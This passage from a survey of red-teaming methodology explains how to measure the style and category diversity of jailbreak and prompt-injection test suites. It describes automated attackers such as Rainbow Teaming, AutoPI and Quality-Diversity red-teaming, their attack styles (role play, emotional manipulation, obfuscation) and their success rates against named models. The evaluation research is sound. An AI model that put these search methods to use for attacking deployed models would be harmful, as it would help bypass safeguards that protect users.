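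Damianakis and Psounis count a class as covered only if it appears in at least 5% of a benchmark's templates, which keeps token entries from counting. Under that rule, the lopsided suite would cover one tone instead of 11. But a percentage threshold requires more templates per class in a larger suite. AgentDyn, which has 11 labelled templates, gets credit for obfuscation with a single template. TaskTracker has roughly seven templates that set up a false situation but gets no credit for that class, because it has 730 templates in all. A minimum number of prompts per category would be a better rule, because the ability to detect a weakness depends on the number of prompts, not their share of the suite.

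### Pairs of categories

A suite can fill every category on two dimensions and still leave most combinations untested. Adding the eight grammatical forms that Klerings and colleagues compared to the 11 tones gives 11 × 8 = 88 pairs. The share of pairs filled is

number of different pairs in the suite / 88

Eleven prompts can cover every tone and every form if each has a different tone and each of the eight forms appears at least once. But they fill only 11 of the 88 pairs of tone and form, or 12.5%. The lopsided suite of 200 prompts can fill at most 18 pairs, or 20%, with eight from its neutral prompts and ten from the other ten prompts. The suite might contain a fearful command and a neutral conditional but no fearful conditional, even though the conditional was the worst form for every model that Klerings and colleagues tested.

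*The Devil is in the Context* found the same pattern in nine prompt-injection benchmarks. On most of its yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether the attack waits for a condition, one category is much rarer than the other. Of the 144 possible pairs of categories from different dimensions, 19 (13%) never occur. Of the 36 pairs that combine two rarer categories, 15 (42%) are missing, compared with only 4 of the other 108. An overall coverage figure of 87% would therefore greatly overstate how well the benchmarks test unusual combinations.

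The audit labelled some benchmarks coarsely. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 distinct attacks from a public competition against an email assistant, but the audit labelled its four scenarios instead of the individual texts. This may be enough to label the attacker's goal, which the scenario fixes, but it can easily miss variation in wording.

To find out whether the gaps matter, the researchers took 40 cases from another benchmark, AgentDojo, and had a language model rewrite each one to combine three chosen properties. GPT-5.6-Luna had resisted all 40 originals but failed on seven of the rewritten cases (17.5%). However, the researchers had chosen this model partly because it resisted every original, so its failure rate could only rise. The rewriting also changed the goals of some attacks. The experiment shows that the perfect score on the originals was misleading, but it doesn't establish that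 the combination of properties caused the seven failures.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts distinct triples of consequence, injection method and environment in addition to measuring attack success rate (ASR), because an attacker can reach a high ASR by exploiting one weakness repeatedly. According to Damianakis and Psounis, a version of ASPIRE that only exploited known weaknesses had a higher ASR than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer unique vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

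Combining the 11 tones and eight forms with the 44 harm categories of *SORRY-Bench* gives 3,872 triples, but 484 prompts can cover every pair. The tester writes a request from each harm category in each tone (44 × 11) and rotates through the eight forms so that each form appears with every category and every tone. Software testers call this pairwise testing. It suits a first search, but it leaves seven eighths of the triples untested, so it may miss failures that require a particular combination of tone, form and subject.

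### Estimating what a source has yet to produce

If prompts come from a random source, such as a chat log, the rare categories in a sample can help estimate how much is still missing. Ecologists have the same problem. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) gives the example of a zoologist on an island who records the species of each animal and wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a new species.

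The standard answer is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. With n observations, of which f₁ belong to categories seen exactly once, the estimated chance is

f₁ / n

If one prompt is removed at random from the 200, the chance that its tone does not appear among the other 199 is 10/200, because ten of the prompts are each the only one in their tone. The estimated share of the source in unseen tones, called the unseen mass, is therefore 5%.

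This estimate can be very imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 200 prompts and 95% confidence, the error bound is 36 percentage points, so the guaranteed range for the unseen mass is zero to 41%. Because the bound has to hold for every possible source, the actual error will usually be much smaller. Still, guaranteeing an error of no more than five points would take more than 10,000 prompts.

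The formula also applies only if labellers can add new tones. If they have to choose from a fixed list of 11, all of which have already occurred, the chance of a new label is zero whatever the formula gives.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to categories with too few examples. It defines the blind-spot mass as the total share of the source in categories that occur fewer than τ times in the sample, where τ is a chosen minimum. When τ is 1, this is the unseen mass, which f₁/n estimates. A higher τ makes sense for red-teaming, because one prompt in a given tone tests very little.

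Pal and colleagues tested the measure on data from wearable sensors and hospital records, not on text. With τ at 5, the blind-spot mass was about 95% in both. They take the match as evidence of a general pattern, but the figure depends heavily on how fine the categories are. In one of their sensor datasets, replacing 14 activities with 78 combinations of activity, tilt and intensity raised the blind-spot mass, although the data stayed the same. The hospital set has only 275 admissions, so 95% means that about 261 of them had a diagnosis code that occurred fewer than five times. Broader codes or more admissions would lower the figure.

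The abstract describes the results as Good-Turing estimates, but the formula in the methods section uses observed frequencies, which assign zero to any style not yet seen. With τ at 1, the blind-spot mass is therefore always zero. The appropriate estimate for unseen styles is f₁/n.

The larger danger is applying the formula to the wrong kind of suite. Böhme used it on a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library, 447 paths through the code had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. Böhme stresses that such estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate, so a tiny estimate is no evidence about very large files if the fuzzer never makes them.

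The statistics also assume that the source keeps sampling in the same way. Böhme's fuzzer changes how it samples when an input finds something new, and as a result a related forecast of how much of the code it would reach was too low. Ten minutes into a run, the forecast for the 15-minute mark was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. An attacker model that learns from its successes breaks the assumption in a similar way.

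f₁/n has no useful meaning for a designed suite. If the author of a 200-prompt suite wrote one prompt in each of ten tones, the estimate is 5%. If the author then adds a second prompt in each of those tones and removes ten neutral ones, the estimate drops to zero because no tone occurs only once, though nobody has learned anything about real attackers. Real attempts can also differ greatly from designed attacks. Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation in 5% of the templates from 13 benchmarks, but in 69% of a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, where people were trying to get past active defences. That is one competition against one kind of assistant, but nobody could have calculated the 69% from the benchmark templates alone.

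### Comparing attackers at equal sample size

AutoPI uses the PIAtlas list both to write attacks and to measure them. For each scenario, it tries an injection for every sub-technique, then reworks those that fail, stopping at the first success. Damianakis and Psounis define its coverage as the share of categories with at least one successful injection. Like the coverage measure in *Jailbreak-Zero*, this share depends on the target model. AutoPI succeeded with 31 of 34 techniques against the open model Qwen3.6-35B but only nine against Claude Haiku 5.5, where the labelling rule was also stricter. A category may be empty because the model resisted, because AutoPI wrote a poor example, or because AutoPI had already succeeded with another technique and stopped.

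They compared AutoPI with three other attackers, PIMiner, Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo. A simple count of techniques favours attackers with more successes, since rare techniques then have more chances to appear. They therefore drew random subsets of the same size from each attacker's successes and averaged the number of techniques per subset, a method ecologists call rarefaction. For instance, a random half of the lopsided suite contains six tones on average, because it includes neutral and each of the other ten has a one-half chance of appearing.

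| Attacker | AgentDojo, all successes | AgentDojo, 98 successes each | IPI Arena, 8 successes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 31 | 22.9 | 8.8 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | not run |

The figures are numbers of techniques, all against Qwen3.6-35B. On AgentDojo, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5, which means much of the lead came from techniques that succeeded only occasionally. Rare successes are still worth knowing about, but the typical variety of the attacks differs much less.

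On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark, the order reverses. A PIMiner injection there carries 5.2 technique labels on average and an AutoPI injection 1.6, so eight injections carry about 42 labels for PIMiner and 13 for AutoPI. Comparing equal numbers of prompts is therefore unfair when some prompts combine many techniques. PIMiner also leads on AgentDojo in samples of eight, and AutoPI moves ahead only at 60 or more successes. A suite that allows several style labels per prompt will have the same problem, and its author should report the average number of labels per prompt alongside the coverage.

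The comparison could also be circular, since AutoPI writes its attacks from the list that defines coverage. The researchers addressed this by labelling every attacker's injections without showing the labelling model which attacker or instruction had produced them. This prevents AutoPI from getting credit for techniques it attempted but failed to express. However, AutoPI still has the advantage of writing from the same definitions that the labelling model applies.

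In their other check, which uses no list of techniques, they masked the attacker's goal in each injection and measured the average distance between embeddings. With 98 successes each, AutoPI and PIMiner scored almost the same under one embedding model, at 0.47 and 0.45, and PIMiner scored higher under another. On the scenarios that the benchmark's standard injection did not break, AutoPI scored higher under both. There is good evidence that working through a list produces attacks that cover more of the list, but mixed evidence that those attacks are more varied in general.

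### Styles missing from the list

The formulas above measure coverage only of the styles on a list, so a suite might score perfectly on 11 tones and eight grammatical forms without containing any verse.

Damianakis and Psounis looked for gaps in PIAtlas by comparing it with 44 earlier schemes. Of the 1,488 categories in those schemes, 779 fitted at least one of the six classes. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reached the model, and none required a seventh class. This is reasonable evidence that PIAtlas omits nothing widely known. But the 44 schemes would not include unpublished techniques, and the classes are broad enough that a technique is unlikely to fall outside all of them. The legibility class, for example, can include ciphers, translation and rewording.

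The scheme's rules for adding a class are also cautious. A new class must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, appear in at least three independent sources or incidents, and have its own defence. These rules keep the scheme stable, but a red team can't wait for a third incident, so it needs an "other" label from the start, with a short note on what made the prompt unusual.

Labellers will not always use it, because a prompt in an unlisted style can seem to have no particular style. In the lopsided suite, labellers may have marked a prompt "neutral" only because it expresses none of the ten other tones, so the 190 neutral prompts could include legal memos, text messages and limericks. If ten of them are in one unlisted style, reading 50 of the 190 at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

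## Measuring diversity from the text itself

Some measures of diversity compare the texts directly, either word by word or through embeddings, so they need no list of styles. They are quick to calculate for thousands of prompts, but most of them respond to any difference between two prompts, and the biggest difference is often the topic.

### Counting repeated words

The word-based measures use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is

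number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

and it equals 1 if no n-gram occurs twice anywhere in the suite. It gives the same score whether one phrase occurs 51 times or 50 phrases occur twice each. N-gram entropy is lower in the first case, because it takes into account how often each phrase occurs. With p(g) as the share of all n-grams that are the n-gram g, it is

−Σ p(g) ln p(g)

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a reference text. The tester scores each prompt against the other prompts in the suite and averages the results. Diversity is then

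1 − average BLEU

which is how Li, Li and Shao (2026), in *TreeTeaming*, measure the variety of the text in their attacks on models that read images. This rewards prompts for avoiding each other's phrases, so replacing words with synonyms raises the score even if the request and the tone stay the same.

### Distances and effective numbers

With embeddings, the commonest measure is the mean pairwise distance. For n prompts with embeddings e_i, it is

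2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(e_i, e_j))

summed over all pairs. It rewards prompts for being far apart on average. The near-duplicate share, which Golchin and Wetter calculated for AdvBench, shows how many prompts have a close copy, but not how much the remaining prompts differ.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that works as an effective number of distinct items. The tester scores the similarity of every pair of prompts, with 1 for identical prompts, and arranges the scores in an n × n table. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ_i add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the suite that varies in one independent direction. The Vendi score is

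exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The Vendi Score of n prompts is 1 if they are all identical and n if no two have anything in common. If two prompts count as identical when they have the same tone and as completely different otherwise, the nonzero eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, scaled to sum to 1, are the shares of the tones. A suite of 190 neutral prompts and one in each of ten other tones then has 1.4 effective tones, while a suite divided evenly among the 11 tones has 11.

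The Vendi score is much better at detecting duplicates than the mean distance. A suite of 100 prompts with nothing in common has a mean distance of 1. If the suite instead contains 50 such prompts, each appearing twice, the mean distance falls only to 0.99, but the Vendi score falls from 100 to 50. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules and found one that ranked among the most diverse by mean distance but last by Vendi score, because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

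The Vendi score is also higher when prompts combine properties in new ways. Suppose each of four prompts is either fearful or calm and either a command or a question, and two prompts that share only one of these properties count as half similar. If both fearful prompts are commands and both calm ones are questions, the score is 2. If the four prompts cover all four combinations, the score is 2.83. The mean distance between prompts is 0.67 in both cases.

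*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores, in which a setting called the order controls how much rare items count. For the lopsided suite, the effective number of tones is 8.5 at order 0.1, 1.4 at order 1 (the original score) and 1.05 at infinite order. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. Low orders come close to counting filled categories, though, so even a single prompt in a tone adds a lot to the score.

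None of these scores measures quality. Friedman and Dieng point out that random noise can get a high Vendi score, and that the score depends on the similarity function. If the function is too sensitive, every suite looks diverse.

### Three topics in one tone, one topic in three tones

Two small sets of harmless prompts show what these measures respond to. One covers three topics, all in a flattering tone, and the other covers only rice, in three different tones.

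| Flattering set | Rice set |
|---|---|
| "You're so clever. How long does cooked rice keep?" | "You're so clever. How long does cooked rice keep?" |
| "You're so clever. When is the museum open today?" | "I'm really scared. How long does cooked rice keep?" |
| "You're so clever. Which paint suits a garden fence?" | "Stop wasting time. How long does cooked rice keep?" |

Every prompt has nine words, three for the tone and six for the question. The last three rows of the next table use word counts instead of learned embeddings to keep the arithmetic simple. Two flattering prompts share three of their nine words, so their similarity is 0.33. Two rice prompts share six words, so their similarity is 0.67.

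| Measure | Flattering set | Rice set |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Entropy of single words | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| 1 − Self-BLEU (single words and pairs) | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Share with a near-duplicate (similarity above 0.6) | 0% | 100% |
| Vendi score | 2.70 | 1.98 |

The flattering set comes out as more diverse on all six measures, although it has only one tone. A tester who used any of them to choose between the sets would pick the one with less variety of tone. Learned embeddings would probably give the same ranking, because developers usually train them to place texts with similar meanings close together.

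The ranking depends on how many words the question takes up relative to the tone. If the tone took six words and the question three, every figure in the table would switch columns. Differences in topic hide differences in style when requests are long and tone markers are short, as in most ordinary messages. Jailbreak prompts often have the opposite proportions.

### When the wording hides the topic

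*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts from an existing jailbreak collection. Three of its sets put many harmful topics into one template, a fixed text that surrounds the request, and three others put a single topic into many templates. The study calculated the embedding and topic measures from each prompt's nearest neighbours instead of from all pairs of prompts.

| Measure | One template, many topics | One topic, many templates |
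|---|---|---|
| Words (1 − Self-BLEU) | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Embedding distance | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Topic distance | 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

On both of the first two measures, two of the three sets with many templates scored higher than every set with one template, presumably because the templates were much longer than the requests inside them. The topic measure, which uses embeddings from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3-1B, separated the two groups with no overlap. Embeddings from two other safety classifiers did not, so training a model to recognize kinds of harm doesn't guarantee that its embeddings measure topic well.

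Ding and colleagues also compared their own attacker with eight existing methods. They found no clear relationship between attack success rate (ASR) and word or embedding diversity, but among the existing methods, greater topic diversity went with a lower ASR. Measures of word diversity can easily miss a repeated theme. One attacker, CALM, wrote mostly about assassins, and another, RFT, mostly about hackers. CALM had higher word diversity than RFT, at 0.21 against 0.15, but only about half of RFT's topic diversity.

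The lack of a relationship between diversity and attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence, because there were few methods and they differed in many ways besides diversity. Ding and colleagues also measured diversity only among successful attacks, which leaves out any varied wording in attacks that failed.

### A score based on one success

Measuring diversity among only the successful prompts can produce odd scores. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated the mean pairwise distance between the prompts that succeeded against GPT-5.2 for each of their attack methods. The scores ranged from 0.82 for a method called EvoSynth to less than 0.001 for their version of Rainbow Teaming, a method designed to find diverse attacks. They concluded that Rainbow Teaming had generated virtually identical prompts.

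A simpler explanation is that Rainbow Teaming had only one successful prompt against GPT-5.2, which left no pairs to compare. Its ASR was 0.5%, which would be one success in 200 requests, and all the published rates are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with that many requests. With no pairs, the formula divides zero by zero, which software could easily report as zero. The same method succeeded 73.5% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which would give about 147 prompts to compare, but the published diversity scores are only for GPT-5.2.

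Two other methods, JOOD and CS-DJ, also scored below 0.001. Their ASRs were 65% and 15%, so a lack of pairs can't explain the low scores. Both methods attack through images, so their variety may be in the images, which a text embedding would not capture.

The other scores combine topic and wording in unknown proportions. CipherChat, which encodes requests, scored only 0.055, although its 14.5% success rate implies successes on 29 different requests. The shared encoding evidently hid most of the difference in topic. A method that sent every request in the same plain style could score fairly high just because the requests differ, so EvoSynth's 0.82 does not measure how many styles it used.

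### Comparing versions of the same request

The simplest way to remove topic is to compare only prompts that make the same request. If the suite has R requests in several versions each, and D_r is the mean distance between the versions of request r, the within-request diversity is

(1/R) × Σ D_r

This value is 0.33 for the rice set and undefined for the flattering set, because each flattering request has only one version. The undefined result is more informative than the 0.67 from the ordinary formula because it shows that the set contains no evidence about variation in style.

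The method works for sets of paired rewrites but not for a sample of real messages, where few people make exactly the same request. It also counts any change of wording as diversity. "How long does cooked rice keep?" and "For what period is boiled rice safe?" are both neutral in tone, but they share only one word, so their distance on the word-count measure is 0.85, compared with 0.33 between the frightened and angry versions. A rewrite that accidentally changes the request also raises the score. Comparing versions of the same request controls for topic, but the tester still needs a distance measure that responds to style.

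### Embeddings trained to represent style

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained embeddings for this purpose on Reddit comments. Each training example contained one comment, a second by the same author and a third by a different author. Training moved the embeddings of the first two closer together and the third further away. In the best version, the third comment came from the same conversation as the first, so topic was a poor clue to authorship.

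To test whether style outweighed topic, they gave the model a sentence and two candidates, one in the same style with different content and the other a paraphrase in a different style. For an informal question about rice, the correct match would be an informal question about a museum, not a formal question about rice. RoBERTa, the language model they started from, chose correctly 5% of the time. Their best version did so 42% of the time, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was 69% when the styles differed in formality, but only 24% when they differed in sentence complexity and 4% when they differed in the use of contractions.

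The test is hard because the wrong candidate shares so many words with the original sentence. In an easier version where topic gave no clue, RoBERTa matched styles correctly 80% of the time even before the extra training. Its embeddings therefore contain a good deal of information about style, but topic affects the distances between them much more.

In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) controlled content more tightly by having GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as formality or the active voice. The feature was present in one sentence of each pair and absent or weaker in the other. Human annotators agreed with these labels 92% of the time. On a similar test averaged over five features, the model trained on these pairs chose style over content 29% of the time, compared with 22% for the model by Wegmann and colleagues. It scored 72%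 on formality but no more than 25% on any other feature.

Performance also depends on which styles are in the training data. A version that Patel and colleagues trained only on the GPT-4 pairs scored 31%, but it scored 18% when they left the tested features and related ones out of training. Testers can use an embedding without a list of style categories, but its developers may have used one to train it. Patel and colleagues' 40 features include politeness and sarcasm but not fear, anger or flattery, so the model may be poor at distinguishing many of the tones that matter for red-teaming.

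*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) is the broadest comparison, with 40 models and 96 datasets. In one test, a model must match texts by style when one of the options is a distractor on the same topic but in an unrelated style. The table shows the accuracy of several methods.

| Method | What it represents | Accuracy with the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | Style | 44.0% |
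| CISR, the model by Wegmann and colleagues | Style | 33.8% |
| Stylometric features | Counts of surface and grammatical features | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Meaning | 23.1% |
| LUAR-CRUD | Authorship | 19.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Meaning | 14.6% |
| Function words | Counts of words such as "the" and "you" | 14.5% |

StyleDistance has a somewhat unfair advantage on the benchmark's content-independence tests, because its training data included two of the 11 datasets in that group. Without those two, its lead over CISR shrinks to about two percentage points. LUAR-CRUD was the best model at finding other texts by the same author, but it did poorly on these tests. Authors tend to return to the same subjects, so a model can recognize them partly by topic.

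Even a successful separation may not isolate the intended aspect of style. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to split embeddings of news headlines into content and style. The split worked poorly because the "style" part mostly captured grammatical structure. That embedding could still help a tester who wants varied grammar, but it would be a bad measure of tone.

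### Function words, sentence length and punctuation

Stylometric features are simpler than embeddings and easier to inspect. A program counts things such as function words, punctuation marks and words per sentence, which gives each prompt a short list of numbers. The tester should rescale every feature to the same spread before calculating distances, or the features with the largest numbers will dominate them. If the score rises, the tester can see which feature changed, which is hard with an embedding.

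In Rivera Soto and colleagues' comparison, a set of surface and grammatical counts did better on the distractor test than the embeddings of meaning in the table. Function words alone came last, although researchers have long used them as a feature independent of topic. Wegmann and colleagues cite evidence that these words sometimes depend on content. For example, questions about duration often use "how long", and instructions use "you" more than descriptions do.

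These features also miss much of what people mean by tone. The three rice prompts express flattery, fear and anger, but they have the same number of words, the same sentence lengths, and one full stop and one question mark each. A stylometric program would find almost no difference between them apart from apostrophes and a few function words. Such features work well for detecting text-message spelling or long formal sentences, but measuring emotion requires labels that people have checked.

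### The effect of length

Prompt length can change a diversity score even if neither style nor topic changes. Suppose a suite draws on a vocabulary of 2,000 words. Its distinct-1 score could be as high as 1 with 200 prompts of ten words each, but no higher than 0.1 with 200 prompts of 100 words each. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) warns that scores are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ, and recommends reporting length alongside them. It also finds that Self-BLEU correlates only weakly with several other scores, so changing the measure can change which suite looks more diverse.

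Embeddings can also respond to length. When Wegmann and colleagues grouped Reddit comments by their original RoBERTa embeddings, some clusters differed mainly in length, with comments averaging 15 characters in one and 1,278 in another. Their style embeddings separated long and short comments less clearly. Adding a fearful sentence to a prompt also makes it longer, so a measure that seems to detect fear may only be detecting the extra words.

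Cutting every text to the length of the shortest is crude, and it works badly for prompts because the request often comes last and would be lost. It is better to write versions of similar length, or to compare only prompts that are close in length. Testers should also state how they handled long texts. In tests on Dutch, Greek and Spanish documents, Rivera Soto and colleagues found that a model called MSR ranked first when they cut long documents off at a fixed length. StyleDistance and CISR did best when the researchers split the documents into chunks and averaged the embeddings.

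### A check for any style measure

A measure of style should rise when style varies and the request stays fixed, and it should stay flat when only the topic varies. Testers can check this with harmless requests before using the measure on a suite. They write, say, ten requests in each of several tones, keep the lengths similar, and have people confirm both the tone and the request. They then calculate the measure for three kinds of set:

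- one request in many tones
- many requests in one tone
- one request in one tone, reworded several times

The reworded set gives a baseline, because any change of wording shifts most scores slightly. A good measure scores the set with many tones well above the baseline and the set with many requests close to it. The word-count distance fails this test because it scores three topics (0.67) higher than three tones (0.33).

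Writing the full grid takes some work, but a sample of naturally occurring prompts can't replace it if tone and topic go together. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, showed how misleading such a sample can be. They trained a classifier to tell two English translations of the Bible apart, and controlled how many passages the two translations had in common in the training data. With C as the passage and S as the translation, they measured the overlap as

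α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation and I(C; S) is how much of it knowing the passage removes. At α = 0, each passage occurs in only one translation, so content alone gives the answer. At α = 1, every passage occurs in both and content gives no clue.

A classifier trained at α = 0 was right 94.9% of the time on test data with the same pattern, but only 55.3% of the time, barely above chance, on test data at α = 1. A classifier trained at α = 1 stayed between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of overlap. A tone classifier could fail in the same way if most of the angry prompts in its training data were about violence and most of the curious ones were about chemistry. It would do well on a test set with the same pattern but label a calm question about violence as angry.

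The check should also include some tones the measure wasn't trained on. StyleDistance did considerably worse on unfamiliar features, and a measure that passes only on familiar tones can't be relied on to find the ones missing from the list.

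## Generating prompts to fill a grid of styles

Once testers know which styles a suite lacks, they can have a language model write the missing prompts. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) automates this by searching for one effective prompt for each of the 100 cells in a grid of ten harm categories and ten attack styles. The styles include slang, misspellings, technical terms and uncommon dialects. They also include role play, emotional manipulation and claims of authority, which change the tone or context of a request more than its wording.

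### The search

The method adapts MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015 that keeps the best solution found so far for each combination of chosen features. A language model writes some starting prompts, and the program then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's harm category, then its style.
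3. The program discards the result if it shares too many phrases with the prompt it came from.
4. The model under test answers the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the prompt with the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

Moving prompts between cells helps because an attack that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another. The attack success rate (ASR) was lower when Samvelyan and colleagues wrote every prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within the same cell.

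After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that 92% of the prompts in the grid got harmful answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only the prompts that won their cells. Each round handled at least 16 prompts, so the search produced 32,000 or more candidates, or roughly 240 per cell after the similarity check. The 92% means that a search of this size found a working prompt for most cells. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary request in slang would succeed.

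### What a full grid shows

A grid can be full without containing a single successful attack, because the first prompt written for an empty cell stays there even if the model refuses it. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares a MAP-Elites search with PAIR, an attacker that refines a prompt over repeated attempts. On one model, PAIR filled 395 cells of a 625-cell grid (63%), while MAP-Elites filled 227 (36%). But MAP-Elites found failures in 146 cells (23%), twice as many as PAIR's 73 (12%). On GPT-5-Mini, no method found any failure by the same threshold, even with 15,000 queries.

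The ASR also depends on the choice of denominator. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) calculates the ASR over the filled cells of its grid. By that rule, the two methods above would score 64% and 18%, and an attacker could raise its score by leaving difficult cells empty. Reporting the number of failures, filled cells and total cells avoids the problem.

In Rainbow Teaming, the style label comes from the instruction given to the rewriting model. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method because classifiers make mistakes and because a model that picks its own styles may neglect some. Those are good reasons for steering a search this way, but the label records the requested style, which the prompt may not match, as happened with some of AutoPI's injections.

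The styles also overlap, so one good prompt can win in many cells with hardly any change. Removing the similarity check raised the ASR from 92% to 99%, but it also raised Self-BLEU, which measures shared phrases, from 0.42 to 0.79. Coverage alone would not reveal this increase in repetition. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies the grid method to AI agents, therefore also measures the diversity of the text in its 64 final prompts.

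Prompts that fill a grid for one model may be a poor test of another. The prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues found for Mistral 7B succeeded 96% of the time on Mistral, with four tries each, but 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B. Prompts from a search aimed at Llama 2 succeeded on it 95% of the time. Both searches used the same 100 combinations of category and style. A tester who reused the Mistral prompts on Llama 2 would have covered all 100 combinations and found almost no failures, even though the model can be made to fail in nearly all of them.

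The search cannot find a style that is missing from the grid, and the ten styles omit verse and undisguised requests. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation, and *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes the same limitation for its 5 × 5 grid of attacks on models that grade reasoning. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts by their text as the search proceeds. The styles then don't have to be named beforehand, but the groups may reflect topic more than style, as most text measures do.

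### Rewarding an attacker for reaching a cell

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) reward the attacker for where its prompts fall in a grid of harm categories and styles. The grid has 154 cells, from the 14 harm categories of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and 11 styles, which are the ten from Rainbow Teaming plus the straightforward request. The researchers object to training attackers with word overlap or embedding distance as the measure of diversity, because two prompts can be far apart on either measure and still use the same tactic for the same kind of harm.

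The attackers are copies of GPT-2, a small language model, trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. For a prompt meant for category c and style s, the reward is

P(c) × P(s) × P(unsafe)

averaged over the model's answers. The first two terms are the probabilities that judge models assign to the intended category and style, and the third is the probability that the answer is unsafe. If they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is 0.36. An attack that works in the wrong style earns little.

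Each of four attackers covers some of the styles. Every 400 training steps, the program reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it already produces most often. The table shows the share of cells filled for three target models. The figures in brackets, calculated from the paper's totals, are the average probability of an unsafe answer in the filled cells.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
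|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark prompts | 11% (0.39) | 12% (0.12) | 13% (0.15) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% (0.52) | 66% (0.52) | 46% (0.85) |
| GFlowNets, which uses embeddings | 74% (0.70) | 75% (0.67) | 80% (0.82) |
| Four specialised attackers | 96% (0.69) | 98% (0.62) | 98% (0.86) |

The benchmark prompts, which come from AdvBench and one other dataset, filled 11% to 13% of the 154 cells. That is about what one would expect, since a suite made up entirely of straightforward requests could fill at most 14 cells, or 9%. The specialised attackers filled far more cells than GFlowNets, but attacks from both were about equally harmful per filled cell, so the gain is almost entirely in the number of cells filled.

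Telling the attacker which cell to aim for seems to matter more than having several attackers. Even before reinforcement learning, training the attacker on prompts labelled with their cells raised coverage by 9 to 15 points. On Gemma-2-9B, two attackers reached 96% coverage, while four and eight both reached 98%.

Rainbow Teaming's low figures are surprising because the method is designed to fill every cell. For these figures, judge models assigned labels based on the finished prompts and answers, so part of the shortfall may come from prompts that didn't match their intended style or category.

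GPT-4.1 labelled the styles during both training and scoring, which could have favoured attackers that learned its quirks. Wang and colleagues therefore relabelled the styles with another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The total score, which adds up the probability of an unsafe answer over the cells, fell by 2% to 10%, and their method still scored highest. But they kept the harm scores from Llama Guard 3, which had also supplied the reward. This is a concern because when Samvelyan and colleagues used a Llama Guard score to choose which prompts to keep, the ASR measured with Llama Guard rose while the ASR measured with GPT-4 fell.

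The comparison also uses the grid to measure diversity. It shows that rewarding an attacker for filling a grid works better by that measure than rewarding it for something else, but it doesn't fairly test whether grids or embeddings define diversity better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles could change the scores, and they leave testing this to future work.

### Varying the imagined author

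A list of styles doesn't specify who is writing. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added a persona, or imagined author, to RainbowPlus, a descendant of Rainbow Teaming. Some personas were red-teaming experts, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. In two further conditions, a language model invented a persona to suit each request. GPT-4o wrote 2,000 prompts per condition, answered them and judged the answers.

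| Imagined author | ASR | Diversity (1 − Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist (expert) | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 13% | 0.54 |
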